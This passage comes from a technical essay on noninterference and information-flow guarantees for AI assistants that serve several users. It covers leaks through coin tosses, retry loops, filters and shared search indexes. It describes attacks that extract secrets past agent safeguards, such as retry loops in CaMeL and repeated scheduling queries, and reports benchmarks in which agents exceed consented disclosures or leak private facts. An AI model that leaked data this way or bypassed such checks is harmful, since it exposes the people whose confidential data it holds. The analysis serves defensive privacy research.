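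Ana signalling with report layouts is a concern even though she could just talk to Ben, because the person with access doesn't have to be the one who wants the leak. Halpern and O'Neill mention a Trojan horse, a malicious program that runs with a trusted user's access. Clark and Hunt give an example, which they credit to David Sands, in which the user leaks the secret without knowing it. A website takes Alice's credit card number and gives her a "special offer" code to enter later for a discount. The code is her card number, encrypted. When she enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob.

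In the one-bit version, the card number is c, the random key is k, and the code is c ⊕ k. When Alice enters the code, the site combines it with the key and outputs k ⊕ (c ⊕ k) = c. The site still passes a test that only checks whether Bob can rule out any of Alice's inputs, because whatever he receives is compatible with everything she could have typed. An assistant that gives people confirmation codes to paste back later could leak data in the same way.

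Clark and Hunt prove that deterministic programs don't have this problem. If a deterministic program is secure against every prepared list of inputs, it is also secure against every way of reacting to its outputs, since a user with enough access could have predicted them all. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that samples its replies, but it does apply under the stricter condition that fixes the seed, because the assistant is then deterministic. If, for each seed, Ben's view is the same whichever list of inputs Ana prepares, the theorem applies to each seed separately, and averaging over seeds shows that Ana can't signal by reacting either. The layout feature fails this condition because, for a given toss, "keep" and "swap" give Ben different layouts.

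### A definition based on strategies

O'Neill and colleagues build these reactions into their definition of probabilistic noninterference. A *user strategy* is a function that takes everything that has happened so far on a user's channel and returns the user's next input. Let a be Ana's strategy, b Ben's, and t a sequence of events on Ben's channel. With a and b fixed, only the program's own random choices are left open. The probability of one path through the program is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and μ(t | a, b) is the total probability of the paths on which Ben sees t. In simplified notation, the program has probabilistic noninterference if

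μ(t | a, b) = μ(t | a′, b) for every a, a′, b and t.

The layout feature fails because Ben gets A in the first report with probability ½ if Ana always keeps the layout, but with probability 1 if she keeps A and swaps B. If the assistant no longer shows her the layout, her click can't depend on the coin toss, and Ben gets A with probability ½ whatever she does.

Their definition protects what Ana does, but not what was in storage when the program started. A program that prints a stored value on Ben's channel passes. They suggest modelling such data as something a user types in at the beginning. For an agent, it is simpler to let stored data and behaviour vary together. If V is Ben's view, v the visible data and h the hidden data, we require

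P(V = t | v, b, h, a) = P(V = t | v, b, h′, a′)

for every v, every b, every t, and any two combinations (h, a) and (h′, a′) that could occur with v. This is demanding, because it means that nothing Ana does through the assistant may affect Ben. If the company wants Ana to be able to send Ben messages through the assistant, it has to count those messages as data that Ben may see.

### Users who compare notes

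Carl works in IT and can read the assistant's logs but, like Ben, isn't allowed to open the acquisition folder. Suppose the masked assistant, which hides the acquisition bit s by giving Ben s ⊕ r, writes its coin toss r to a log. Neither Ben's draft nor Carl's log entry alone gives any information about s, so the distance is 0 for each of them. But (s ⊕ r) ⊕ r = s, so they can compare notes and learn whether the company plans an acquisition, which makes the distance 1 for the two of them together.

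Treating users with the same permissions as one user doesn't catch this, because Ben and Carl have different permissions. Ben can see his department's budget, and Carl can see the logs. Woizekowski and van der Meyden (2016), in *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case*, study how to turn a policy for many users into a series of questions about two groups of users, one with secrets and one without. They divide the users so that the policy allows no flow from anyone in the group with secrets to anyone in the other group, and call this division a *cut*. They argue that since no one in the other group may learn the secrets alone, it is reasonable to expect that its members can't learn them together.

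For probabilistic noninterference, let G be a group of users and V_G their views taken together. Let v_G be all the data that at least one member may see, and h_G all the data that no member may see. The members may share what they have seen before any of them sends the next message, so b_G is a strategy for the whole group. Let a stand for the strategies of everyone else. The requirement is

P(V_G = t | v_G, b_G, h_G, a) = P(V_G = t | v_G, b_G, h′_G, a′)

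for every group G and all values of the other symbols, with the same proviso that the combinations can occur. If Ana is in the group, the folder is part of v_G, and the requirement no longer protects it. It also doesn't stop Ben and Carl from working something out by combining data that each of them is allowed to see.

Twenty employees can form more than a million groups, but for stored data we only have to check one group per folder. For each folder, we check that the combined view of everyone who may not open it has the same distribution when only that folder changes. Any smaller group of these people sees part of what they see together, so the distribution of its view doesn't change either. The same checks cover changes to several hidden folders at once, because we can change the folders one at a time, as long as every combination of contents is possible.

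Woizekowski and van der Meyden study two possibilistic definitions of security and show that whether such a shortcut works depends on which one is used. For generalized noninterference, it is enough to pool, for each level of clearance, everyone who lacks it. For nondeducibility on inputs, which requires that observers cannot rule out anything the hidden users may have done, checking every cut is stricter than pooling this way. Many papers instead pool each user only with those whose information that user may receive. Ben and Carl would then be pooled only if somebody without access to the folder may receive information from both. Woizekowski and van der Meyden conclude that checking every cut is the most robust approach.

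They also warn against checking hidden sources one at a time, since an observer may learn something about two sources together without learning anything about either alone. Suppose Ben can see whether two secret budgets moved in the same direction. If they did, he knows that they moved together but can't tell whether they rose or fell. The definition above covers this case because h_G contains everything hidden from the group, and all of it may change at once.

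### Runs that stop without a result

An agent can also crash, loop forever or stop because a security check blocks it. Garby and colleagues represent such runs with a *subdistribution*, a list of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. The difference from 1 is the probability that the run produces no result.

If we required equal subdistributions, the missing probability would have to be equal too, so hidden data could not affect how often runs finish. Most systems that track information flow guarantee a weaker property called *termination-insensitive* noninterference, under which hidden data may influence whether a run finishes, but nothing else. For a deterministic program, this means that if two runs with the same visible data both finish, their visible results are the same. The right definition for a program with random behaviour is less obvious.

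One idea is to look only at the runs that finish and require the same distribution of results among them. Garby and colleagues tried this and found that it was the wrong definition. To see why, suppose the assistant tosses a coin to choose between recommending a freeze and recommending new hires. If the coin picks new hires and the company plans an acquisition, the run gets stuck:

| | Freeze | New hires | No result |
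|---|---|---|---|
| No acquisition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Acquisition planned | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Among the runs that finish, the probability of a freeze is 0.5 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so the program fails the test. But the folder has no effect when the coin picks a freeze, and affects only whether the run finishes when the coin picks new hires. Each result of the toss therefore gives a deterministic program that satisfies the termination-insensitive definition, and choosing between the two with a fair coin should not produce a program that fails.

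Garby and colleagues instead ask whether the two rows could become equal if more of the runs finished. Two subdistributions μ and ν are *compatible* if there is a subdistribution ω with

μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and ν(y) ≤ ω(y) for every result y.

A program has *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* if any two inputs that look the same to an observer give compatible subdistributions over what the observer can see. In the example, ω can be the top row. To check compatibility by hand, we can add up the larger of the two probabilities for each result. The subdistributions are compatible exactly when this sum is at most 1. In the example, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For the leaky assistant, it is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so that assistant fails.

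Garby and colleagues derived the definition from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki. They then found that Smith and Alpízar had already proposed essentially the same property, along with versions of the following three results.

For a deterministic model, the definition is the same as the usual termination-insensitive one. Each run gives one result with probability 1 or no result. If two runs gave different results, ω would have to sum to 2, so two runs that both finish must give the same result.

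If the program always finishes, the definition is the same as full probabilistic noninterference. In that case μ and ν each add up to 1. Since ω is at least as large as both everywhere and adds up to no more than 1, it must equal both, so μ = ν.

In between, the average probability of not finishing limits the leak, as mentioned earlier. If μ and ν are compatible, and d(μ) and d(ν) are the probabilities that no result appears, then

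½ Σ |μ(y) − ν(y)| ≤ ½ (d(μ) + d(ν)).

This bound follows from the check by hand. The sum of the differences is twice the sum of the larger values, minus the totals of μ and ν. The larger values add up to at most 1, and the totals are 1 − d(μ) and 1 − d(ν), so the sum of the differences is at most d(μ) + d(ν). In the coin example, both sides of the bound are 0.25.

The left-hand side counts only results. If Ben can tell that a run has failed, "no result" is one more thing he can see, and the limit becomes the larger of d(μ) and d(ν) instead of their average. In the coin example the distance is then 0.5. With the earlier failure rates of 2% and 4%, the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.04.

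The guarantee becomes weak when failures are common. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin as before, and a final check that can read the folder blocks 80% of the drafts that don't fit the company's plans. With an acquisition planned, Ben gets a freeze with probability 0.5 and new hires with probability 0.1. Without one, these probabilities are swapped. The two distributions are compatible, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the run fails 40% of the time in both cases, so Ben learns nothing from a failure. But seeing a freeze multiplies his odds that an acquisition is planned by five.

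### Refusals and retries

Termination-insensitive definitions suit an observer who can't tell whether a run has stopped or is still going, but people who use an assistant usually can. An error message or "I can't help with that" on Ben's screen is an output like any other, so its probability must not depend on the folder.

Definitions also differ on what the arrival of an answer may reveal. O'Neill and colleagues discuss a program that reads a secret number, loops forever if the number is 0, and otherwise prints 1 on the public channel. They assume users can't observe that a program will never finish, but this one still fails their definition because anyone who sees the 1 knows the secret isn't 0. It passes the termination-insensitive definition, which treats always printing 1 and never printing anything as compatible.

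The difference matters most when something can start the run again. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, a defence for agents in which a model writes a program for each task and an interpreter checks where the data in it may go. The interpreter runs inside a retry loop that the checks don't cover. A termination-insensitive guarantee allows a secret to affect whether the interpreter blocks a single attempt, but the loop can detect the result and try again with a different program. If the acquisition folder contains a price between 0 and 1,023 million, the price fits in ten binary digits, so ten attempts, each blocked if a different digit is 1, reveal all of it. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the problem, but this gives no formal guarantee.

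A retry loop can also increase the leak when Ben never sees a failure. If the assistant silently retries until it has a draft, and the attempts are independent, the draft Ben gets has the same distribution as the results of attempts that finish. That distribution is therefore the right thing to compare here, although it was wrong for a single attempt. In the coin example, Ben now always gets a freeze if the company plans an acquisition, and gets one half the time if it doesn't. With the check that blocks 80% of unsuitable drafts, the probabilities of a freeze become 5/6 and 1/6, and the distance rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Because a guarantee for one attempt doesn't carry over to the loop, the comparison has to treat all the attempts as one run. Garby and colleagues' agent does this by keeping its retry loop inside the interpreter that enforces the rules.

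## When should full independence be required, and when is some dependence legitimate?

The definitions so far take the division between visible and hidden data as given and allow no exceptions. This is too strict for many tasks. For example, if nothing in Ana's calendar may affect what Ben sees, the assistant can't find a time for them to meet.

### Where strict independence costs little

A company that sells one assistant to many businesses may keep all their records in a single search index. Alpay and Alpay use the term *tenant-scoped privacy* for the rule that a caller to such a service may use only the records the policy admits, even if the index can reach others. A tenant is one customer. Customers have good reason to want more than a promise that the assistant won't quote their files. If two competitors both ask for advice on prices, the advice to one could shift with the other's costs.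 Neither needs the other's data, so full independence doesn't make the assistant worse at anything they have a right to expect from it. However, it does prevent the provider from using what it learned from one customer to improve its answers to another.

Banks have information barriers for a slightly different reason. The team advising on an acquisition may not pass what it knows to the traders, because the bank must not trade on it. Suppose an assistant serves both groups and recommends the target's shares a little more often when the deal team's files contain a bid. The bid then affects the bank's trades, and that dependence is itself the harm, even if no trader ever learns of the bid. The bank wants to be able to tell a regulator that its traders would have received the same advice without the deal, which is a claim of noninterference.

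People also tell assistants things in private. Ana may tell her assistant about an illness, and the same assistant may answer on her behalf in her team's group chat. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, a benchmark for this situation, point out that a reply in a group reaches everyone at once. With K private facts and N people, there are N × K judgments to make about whether a person may learn a fact, and revealing a fact to even one person who shouldn't know it is a leak. Ten facts and 19 colleagues require 190 judgments. None of these judgments is needed if the replies are independent of everything Ana said in private.

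Ana might not want that, though. Ruzzetti and colleagues consider a reply useful only if it takes the user's preferences or constraints into account. If her manager asks in the chat whether she can take extra shifts, a good assistant declines without mentioning the illness, but its answer still depends on what she said in private.

### Tasks that need some dependence

Scheduling has the same structure. An assistant whose proposed times had the same distribution whatever Ana's calendar contained would be picking them blindly.

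Negotiating for a client also reveals some of her private information. If she will pay at most €90,000, her agent should turn down an offer at €95,000 and may accept one at €85,000. If her limit is €80,000, it should turn down both. The seller therefore learns something about the limit from every response. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, MAGPIE, with 200 negotiations among three to seven users. Agents in these negotiations can't withhold the private information without giving up on the task.

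Reports often combine data that their readers aren't allowed to see individually. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that guards a salary database. The HR director, who is allowed to see the salaries, asks for the company's total salary bill. Now suppose Ben needs his department's total to plan next year's budget, but isn't allowed to see what each colleague earns. Under strict independence, the assistant can't tell him the total, because it changes whenever a salary does.

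### Equal distributions for equal releases

Instead of dropping the requirement for such tasks, we can relax it by a stated amount. The policy first approves a function D of the data, such as the department's total payroll, that Ben may learn. This deliberate release is called *declassification*. The assistant then has to treat two states of the hidden data alike only if D has the same value for both:

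P(Y ∈ E | v, h) = P(Y ∈ E | v, h′) whenever D(v, h) = D(v, h′),

for every set of views E and all combinations that can occur. As before, Y is Ben's view, v the visible data and h the hidden data. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, state this condition for agents, in one version for single outputs and another for probabilities. Alpay and Alpay's definition of security also has a function for permitted leakage.

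If D is constant, every pair of states has to give the same distribution, and we are back at strict independence. If D is the whole of the hidden data, the condition rules out nothing. In between, D is an upper limit on what Ben can learn, and the assistant may always reveal less. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two states h and h′ with the same value of D, and any view y that is possible in them,

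P(h | v, y) / P(h′ | v, y) = π(h | v) / π(h′ | v),

where π is what Ben believed beforehand. The view may tell him the department's total, but it doesn't change the odds between two sets of salaries that add up to it.

### The calendar example

Suppose Ana's day has eight one-hour slots. Ben wants to meet her, and the assistant can see both calendars. The company could approve any of several functions to determine what Ben learns about Ana's calendar. A function with n possible values releases at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

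| What Ben may learn | Possible values | Most it can release |
|---|---|---|
| Free or busy for each slot | 2⁸ = 256 | 8 bits |
| The first slot free for both, or "none" | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| Whether any slot suits both | 2 | 1 bit |

The second function is enough to arrange a meeting. If Ben is free all day and the answer is slot 4, he learns that Ana is busy in the first three slots and free in the fourth, but nothing about the rest of her day. The answer usually reveals less than the limit. If each of Ana's slots is free with probability ½, independently of the others, the answer is slot i with probability 1/2ⁱ, so it reveals just under 2 bits on average.

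The limit holds only for a single request. Ben can block out every slot in his own calendar except slot 1 and ask for a meeting. The answer is "slot 1" if Ana is free then and "none" if she is busy. By repeating this for each of the eight slots, he learns her whole free-or-busy pattern. Alternatively, he can start with an empty calendar, block every slot up to and including the one in the latest answer, and ask again. If Ana has four free slots, this takes at most five requests.

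So if Ben may ask m times, the released function is the combination of all m answers, (D₁, …, Dₘ), and Ana should be asked to approve that combination. The company could limit the number of requests, or it could accept that Ben will be able to learn the whole pattern, and tell Ana so.

Even the full free-or-busy pattern leaves out why a slot is busy. In the main example from Pandey and colleagues, a user lets an assistant share when she is free or busy. The assistant offers slot 10 if one of her busy slots holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it holds a confidential interview. She is free in both slots either way, so both offers are acceptable. But the offer changes with the reason she is busy, while the free-or-busy pattern stays the same, so the assistant has released something that D doesn't cover. This kind of leak is possible because an assistant usually has several acceptable answers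 to choose from.

### What, who, where and when

The function D specifies only what Ben may learn. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify the goals of research on deliberate release by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. They also ask whether an attacker could misuse the release mechanism to extract more than intended, as Ben does with his repeated requests.

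A complete policy for Ana's calendar would need to answer each question. *What* could be the first common slot. *Who* could be Ana, so that Ben can't enlarge the release by claiming that she agreed to it. *Where* could be the scheduling tool alone, so the assistant may not use her free slots to guess her workload when it writes a draft for Ben. *When* could be once for each meeting that Ben actually needs, because without a rule about *when*, he can recover all eight slots even if D is well chosen.

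### Approving each step is not enough

Agents commonly have a guard that checks each action before it happens, but several approved actions can together have a result that nobody approved. Suppose Ben is allowed to ask for his department's total payroll at any time. It is €840,000 before a colleague leaves and €775,000 afterwards, and nothing else has changed. Ben can now work out that the colleague earned €65,000, although he was allowed to see both totals.

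Pandey and colleagues tested agents on a calendar task with this problem. Each disclosure was allowed on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited total. An agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, which is no clear improvement. A guard that kept a running count of what the agent had disclosed stopped every violation and blocked none of the harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard, so how often violations happen depends on the model.

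A running count can't detect the violation in the interview example because, as with strict noninterference, the violation shows only when we compare two runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. A monitor could prevent these leaks by blocking every disclosure after the agent has read why a slot is busy, but it would also block many harmless disclosures.

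They also gave the steps of the two runs to nine language models, one step at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked one in 3 of 30 cases, and in 1 of 30 harmless ones. The same models recognized the leak far more often when they could compare both runs side by side. Eight flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 cases.

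In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduler, Pandey and colleagues counted no violations in 80 runs. A first analysis had found a significant difference between the two hidden reasons, but when they read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The difference came from a program that counted a word in the text. They dismissed the difference because their definition compares only the parts of the message that matter to the policy, such as the slots, any stated reason and the recipient. This choice is debatable, because if the wording did vary with the hidden reason, someone who read the whole message could learn about that reason. The definition used here, which includes the full text in the view, would count that as a leak.

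Pandey and colleagues note that prevention is easier than detection here. If the assistant writes its message from the approved information alone, the reason a slot is busy can't affect the message. This requires an extra run of the model, and the assistant loses any help the withheld information would have given.

### "There is a file you may not open"

If Ben asks whether the company has any documents about an acquisition, the assistant could tell him that there is a folder he may not open. If there were no folder, it would have to say something else. Ben could then always tell from the answer whether the folder exists, so the total variation distance is 1, and strict independence forbids an honest explanation for the refusal. Goguen and Meseguer's file example also rules out an honest explanation, since the system always tells the user that the file doesn't exist.

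People who want to hide a file's existence can argue that its existence is often the secret. For an acquisition, an internal investigation or a patient record at a particular clinic, knowing that the file exists may be most of what an outsider wanted to know. A refusal can also reveal more than a file's existence. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a system that places checks around a model with several users and replaces any reply containing a string protected from that user with a fixed refusal. Even though the wording never changes, a user can learn something from which requests are refused. Suppose the name of the acquisition target is protected, and Ben asks the assistant, in five separate messages, to write one sentence about each of five companies. If only one request is refused, he can infer which company is the target.

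On the other side, Ben may be making decisions based on the answer. If the assistant tells him there is nothing on the subject, he may repeat work a colleague has already done, or assure his manager that no such plan exists. He also can't ask for access to a folder he doesn't know about. Yang and colleagues argue that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions, and Ben can't easily contest a refusal that looks like an empty search result. Software that tells people something false is also objectionable in itself.

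Some of the conflict goes away if the assistant's answer depends on the question instead of the data. It can tell everyone who searches, "I only searched documents you can open, and there may be others." This message is true and stays the same whether or not there is a folder. For the most sensitive subjects, such as possible acquisitions, the assistant can decline to answer, as long as it also declines when no acquisition is planned. Neither response tells Ben which folder to request or whom to ask, so the company could add a general contact for access requests.

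For ordinary files, it makes more sense to treat a file's existence as approved information. D could then include the titles of locked project folders but leave out folders marked as confidential, so a user who finds no locked folder learns nothing about the confidential ones. The company has to decide which folders to mark before anyone searches for them, and people who create a sensitive folder may forget to mark it.

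### Contextual integrity

Someone still has to decide what D should be. Privacy researchers often turn to *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that information should flow according to the norms of the social setting it comes from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five features of a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence. Ana may tell HR about a medical appointment in confidence, but HR's assistant would break a norm if it told Ben about the appointment when he asked whether she was free.

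Only a breach of norms counts as a violation, and *Capable but Careless* (2026), which applies the theory to agents that operate computers, stresses that sending sensitive text isn't a violation in itself. Strict noninterference doesn't make this distinction, since it forbids any effect of the hidden data on Ben, however customary or harmless. The two accounts are more compatible when noninterference allows a released function. Under office norms, colleagues may know when Ana is unavailable but not why. If we take her free-or-busy pattern as D, relaxed noninterference requires that Ben learn nothing more from the assistant. Gupta and colleagues draw the same line in their benchmark, where it is appropriate for scheduling to share that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not to share the medical reason.

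Norms and noninterference still disagree in some cases. Norms can allow a flow that the permissions forbid, such as telling a paramedic about Ana's medication after she collapses at work. An assistant with a fixed D would have to refuse unless somebody had planned for this case. Norms can also prohibit a flow that noninterference allows. For example, Ana's manager may know that she is getting divorced, and the assistant may use this to give an important project to someone else. The manager is allowed to see everything involved, so no hidden data has reached him. Gupta and colleagues therefore label each fact twice, once for who may see it and once for whether it should influence the task. We could express the second label with the same formula by treating the divorce as hidden from the decision instead of from a person.

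Noninterference is stricter than office norms about faint effects of hidden data. If an agent's drafts recommend a freeze slightly more often when an acquisition is planned, a person judging them by office norms would probably accept them, because nobody appears to be passing on information.

Noninterference and contextual integrity also differ in who has to exercise judgment. People choose D once for noninterference and the system has to respect it, while an agent following contextual integrity may have to work out the norms during each conversation, and its idea of them can drift. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of groups of agents, agents that saw others disclose private facts became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable. People don't fully agree on the norms either. Human annotators matched Gupta and colleagues' labels for whether a fact was appropriate in 86.5% of cases,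 and their labels for who may see it in 80.6%.

### How well models apply such norms unaided

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as gatekeepers for protected information such as a salary database. Each model had a list of authorized users. Simulated users then asked for the information over up to ten rounds, and some of them used pressure, role-play or false claims of authorization. Each model was scored from 0 to 100 on privacy, meaning how well it avoided unauthorized disclosure, and on utility, meaning how well it served authorized users.

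| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything secret, partly by refusing people who had a right to an answer. Privacy tended to get worse during a conversation, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.2 had a perfect privacy score, but when Yang and colleagues reran the same episodes with only the attacker speaking, it leaked in 32% of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less when alone with the attacker. A good score in one arrangement of users is therefore weak evidence about another.

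In one scheduling test, the model had to find a time that suited every required attendee. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate fell from 85.2% when participants stated their availability at the start to 75.0% when they revealed it only on request.

Gupta and colleagues gave eight models a general instruction to put privacy first, rather than explicit rules like those above, and left them to judge which facts a task needed. Their 265 scenarios include assigning work and discharging hospital patients, and each has a correct solution that reveals nothing inappropriate. They counted a violation when an inappropriate fact appeared in the material the agent gathered for its decision in at least one of three runs. A single agent with access to everything included 19.3% of the inappropriate facts with GPT-6 Astra and 40.3% with Claude Fable 5.1. When each user had a separate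 agent that could see only that user's data, the rates fell to 11.9% and 11.4%. But the separate agents gathered only about two thirds of the facts they needed, compared with over 90% for the single agent. Even in the best arrangement, about 80% of runs either leaked something or missed a necessary fact.

GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a single agent, shared some types of fact far more often than others. It shared 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical reason for being unavailable. Its rate was highest, at 42.9%, for facts that looked relevant to the decision but should not have affected it. Ana's free-or-busy pattern requires separating a useful fact from the reason behind it, which the model often failed to do.

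Sensitive information is harder to protect in group chats. Ruzzetti and colleagues ran 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant had private memories about its user. When they compared group chats with private replies, they told the model which people should not receive the sensitive information. Six of the seven models still did worse in groups. GPT-5.5, for example, leaked in 26.7% of group replies and 14.2% of private ones.

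Fan and colleagues moved permission decisions out of the model. Their system works out what each user may see before the model runs, writes each user's reply in a separate context, and searches the result for protected strings. On Yang and colleagues' access tests, it scored 1.000 out of 1 for privacy with all four models tested. With DeepSeek, utility rose from 0.60 to 0.99. The privacy score should be interpreted with care because it counts a leak only when a protected string appears in a reply, and the final check removes exactly those replies. Like other word searches, both the score and the check miss paraphrases and recommendations that change with the secret.

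## Under what conditions can a mediator guarantee independence?

The blind assistant never receives the acquisition folder, so its drafts don't need to be checked to protect the folder. A real assistant has a memory, a search tool and a server that also handles other people's requests, so the folder can influence Ben's draft by several routes even if nobody puts the folder's text in the context. A mediator has to close all of these routes.

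### Six conditions

The conditions and proof below are an original derivation from the definitions above, not a published theorem. Ben's view is independent of the hidden data if all of these hold:

1. Everything that reaches the model in Ben's runs, and everything that reaches Ben, goes through the mediator.
2. The context for Ben's runs depends only on data visible to him, his own inputs and earlier steps of those runs.
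3. The model's weights, its instructions and the state of its tools never depend on the hidden data.
4. The random numbers in Ben's runs are fresh and independent of the hidden data.
5. The memory that Ben's runs read comes only from data visible to him.
6. The mediator's own refusals, rankings and counts do not depend on the hidden data.

As before, v is the visible data and h the hidden data, but h now also includes whatever Ana and others with access to the folder do through the assistant. Ben chooses his messages by some fixed strategy. Let Sᵢ be a full record of Ben's side after turn i: the weights, instructions, tool state and memory that his runs use, every context and model output so far, and everything he has sent and seen.

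The proof is by induction over turns. Before the first turn, the record S₀ holds only the weights, instructions, tool state and memory. The conditions require that these don't depend on h, so S₀ has the same distribution for every h.

Now suppose that Sᵢ₋₁ has the same distribution for every h. In turn i, Ben picks a message based on what he has seen. The mediator builds a context, the model computes its probabilities, and the sampler draws an output. The mediator then delivers the output, changes it or refuses it, and the tools and memory update. Each step takes its inputs from the earlier record, the visible data and some new random numbers Uᵢ. We can therefore write the whole turn as Sᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁, v, Uᵢ), where F is a fixed rule. The hidden data is not an input to F, because everything has to enter through the mediator, and neither the contexts it builds nor its own decisions depend on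 h. This gives

P(Sᵢ = s | v, h) = Σ P(Sᵢ₋₁ = s′ | v, h) · P(F(s′, v, Uᵢ) = s),

where the sum runs over all earlier records s′. The first factor is the same for every h by assumption. The second doesn't contain h, because the random numbers are fresh and independent of it. So Sᵢ has the same distribution for every h, and by induction this is true after every turn. Ben's view is part of the record, so its distribution is the same too.

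The proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves. Even if F contained a model that leaks whatever it can, the result would hold, because the model would have no hidden data to leak. A company can therefore replace the model without losing the guarantee, as long as the new weights also satisfy the conditions. The stricter seed condition also holds, since the same starting point and random numbers always give Ben the same view. As shown earlier, meeting that condition prevents Ana from signalling to him by reacting to random choices.

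If Ben's view includes response times, the conditions must also cover them, so Ana's requests must not slow his down. This is hard to achieve on a shared server.

### How the conditions can fail

Suppose the mediator controls the assistant's search tool, but the assistant can also run code on a server that stores the folder. The code can read the folder directly, so the folder's contents can reach the model without passing through the mediator. Hidden information can also bypass the mediator and reach Ben. For example, the calendar might automatically notify him when Ana books a room for the deal team.

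A context can leak hidden information even if it contains only documents that Ben may open. Suppose Ben may open two budget forecasts, but the context has room for only one. If the mediator includes the pessimistic forecast when the company plans an acquisition and the optimistic one when it doesn't, Ben's draft will depend on the folder. The condition therefore restricts what the context depends on, not just what it contains.

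The model's weights depend on the folder if the company trains the model overnight on all company documents. The instructions depend on it if a manager who knows about the deal adds "be cautious about new hires" to the assistant's standing instructions. In both cases, an auditor who checks only the documents in the context will find nothing wrong.

The random numbers have to be fresh. Suppose Ana asks the assistant for a random six-digit door code, and Ben later asks for one in the same words. If the software starts both runs with the same seed and the same context, Ben gets Ana's code. What he sees then depends completely on data hidden from him, even though nothing was copied from her run to his.

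*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives an example of a leak through memory. A research group's agent learns one user's preferred methods while she runs crystallography experiments, and it writes them into a shared "playbook". These notes may hint at unpublished work, which the agent may reveal by summarizing the playbook when a colleague asks what the group is doing. As with contexts, the decision to store something can also leak information. If the assistant saves a public fact about Ben's budget only because Ana's deal made it relevant, the note's presence in memory reveals something about the deal to Ben's runs.

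### A filter that reveals what it deletes

The condition on the mediator's own decisions is easy to break by accident, because a filter that looks for secret data normally has to read that data.

Suppose the folder contains a secret digit, and Ben asks the assistant for random digits. The model never receives the secret, and it gives each of the ten digits with probability 1/10. A filter discards any answer that matches the secret digit and has the model draw again. Ben now sees the secret digit with probability 0 and each of the other nine with probability 1/9.

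Ben can identify the secret digit once he has seen the other nine. If he asks for 50 digits, the chance that a particular one of those nine never appears is (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.0028. The chance that at least one never appears is at most nine times that, or about 0.025, so Ben learns the secret with probability at least 0.97.

The filter causes the entire leak. Without it, the assistant would have printed every digit, including the secret one, about five times in those 50 answers, and Ben would have learned nothing. A short test can easily miss the leak, since the total variation distance for a single answer is only 1/9. Replacing the digit with the word "removed" instead of drawing again doesn't help much. Each of the other digits then has probability 1/10, and 50 answers still reveal the secret with probability at least 0.95.

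Bhattarai and Vu argue that the component that approves an agent's actions should be deterministic and not a language model, since an attacker can persuade a language model to approve actions it shouldn't. They prove that if every action has to pass such a component, and it applies the policy correctly, no output of the model can cause a forbidden action. The digit filter is deterministic, contains no language model, and never lets the forbidden digit through. It still leaks information because people can draw inferences from missing outputs, and the guarantee only covers which outputs get through.

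A filter avoids this problem if its decisions don't depend on the secret. For example, it could remove every digit from Ben's answers. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel-management system that masks contact details based on the name of the database column instead of their content. This sometimes masks too much, such as a switchboard number in a column called "phone", but the choice of what to mask doesn't depend on anyone's phone number.

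Filters that look for particular values can also miss them. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested a filter that detects protected values in messages between agents, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises them if not. It reduced the share of protected values that got through from 96.7% to 29.25%, and it had failed to detect 95.5% of those that still got through. It also preserved 94.1% of the disclosures that the policy allowed, compared with 20.5% for a filter that removed everything sensitive. Such a filter can be useful for agents that have to handle hidden data, but it doesn't satisfy the conditions above.

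### Search results that depend on forbidden files

An assistant usually finds documents with a search engine, so the order and number of results affect its context. Companies often keep one index for all users. Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, explain that a separate index for each user is secure but wasteful, because the system has to index each file once for every user who may open it.

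They call a search result inconsistent with a user's permissions if any aspect of it, including the order of the files, depends on the contents of files that the user can't read. Requiring consistency is therefore requiring noninterference for search results. A system with a shared index leaks information in at least two ways if it takes the obvious approach of processing every query the same way for everybody and removing the forbidden files at the end.

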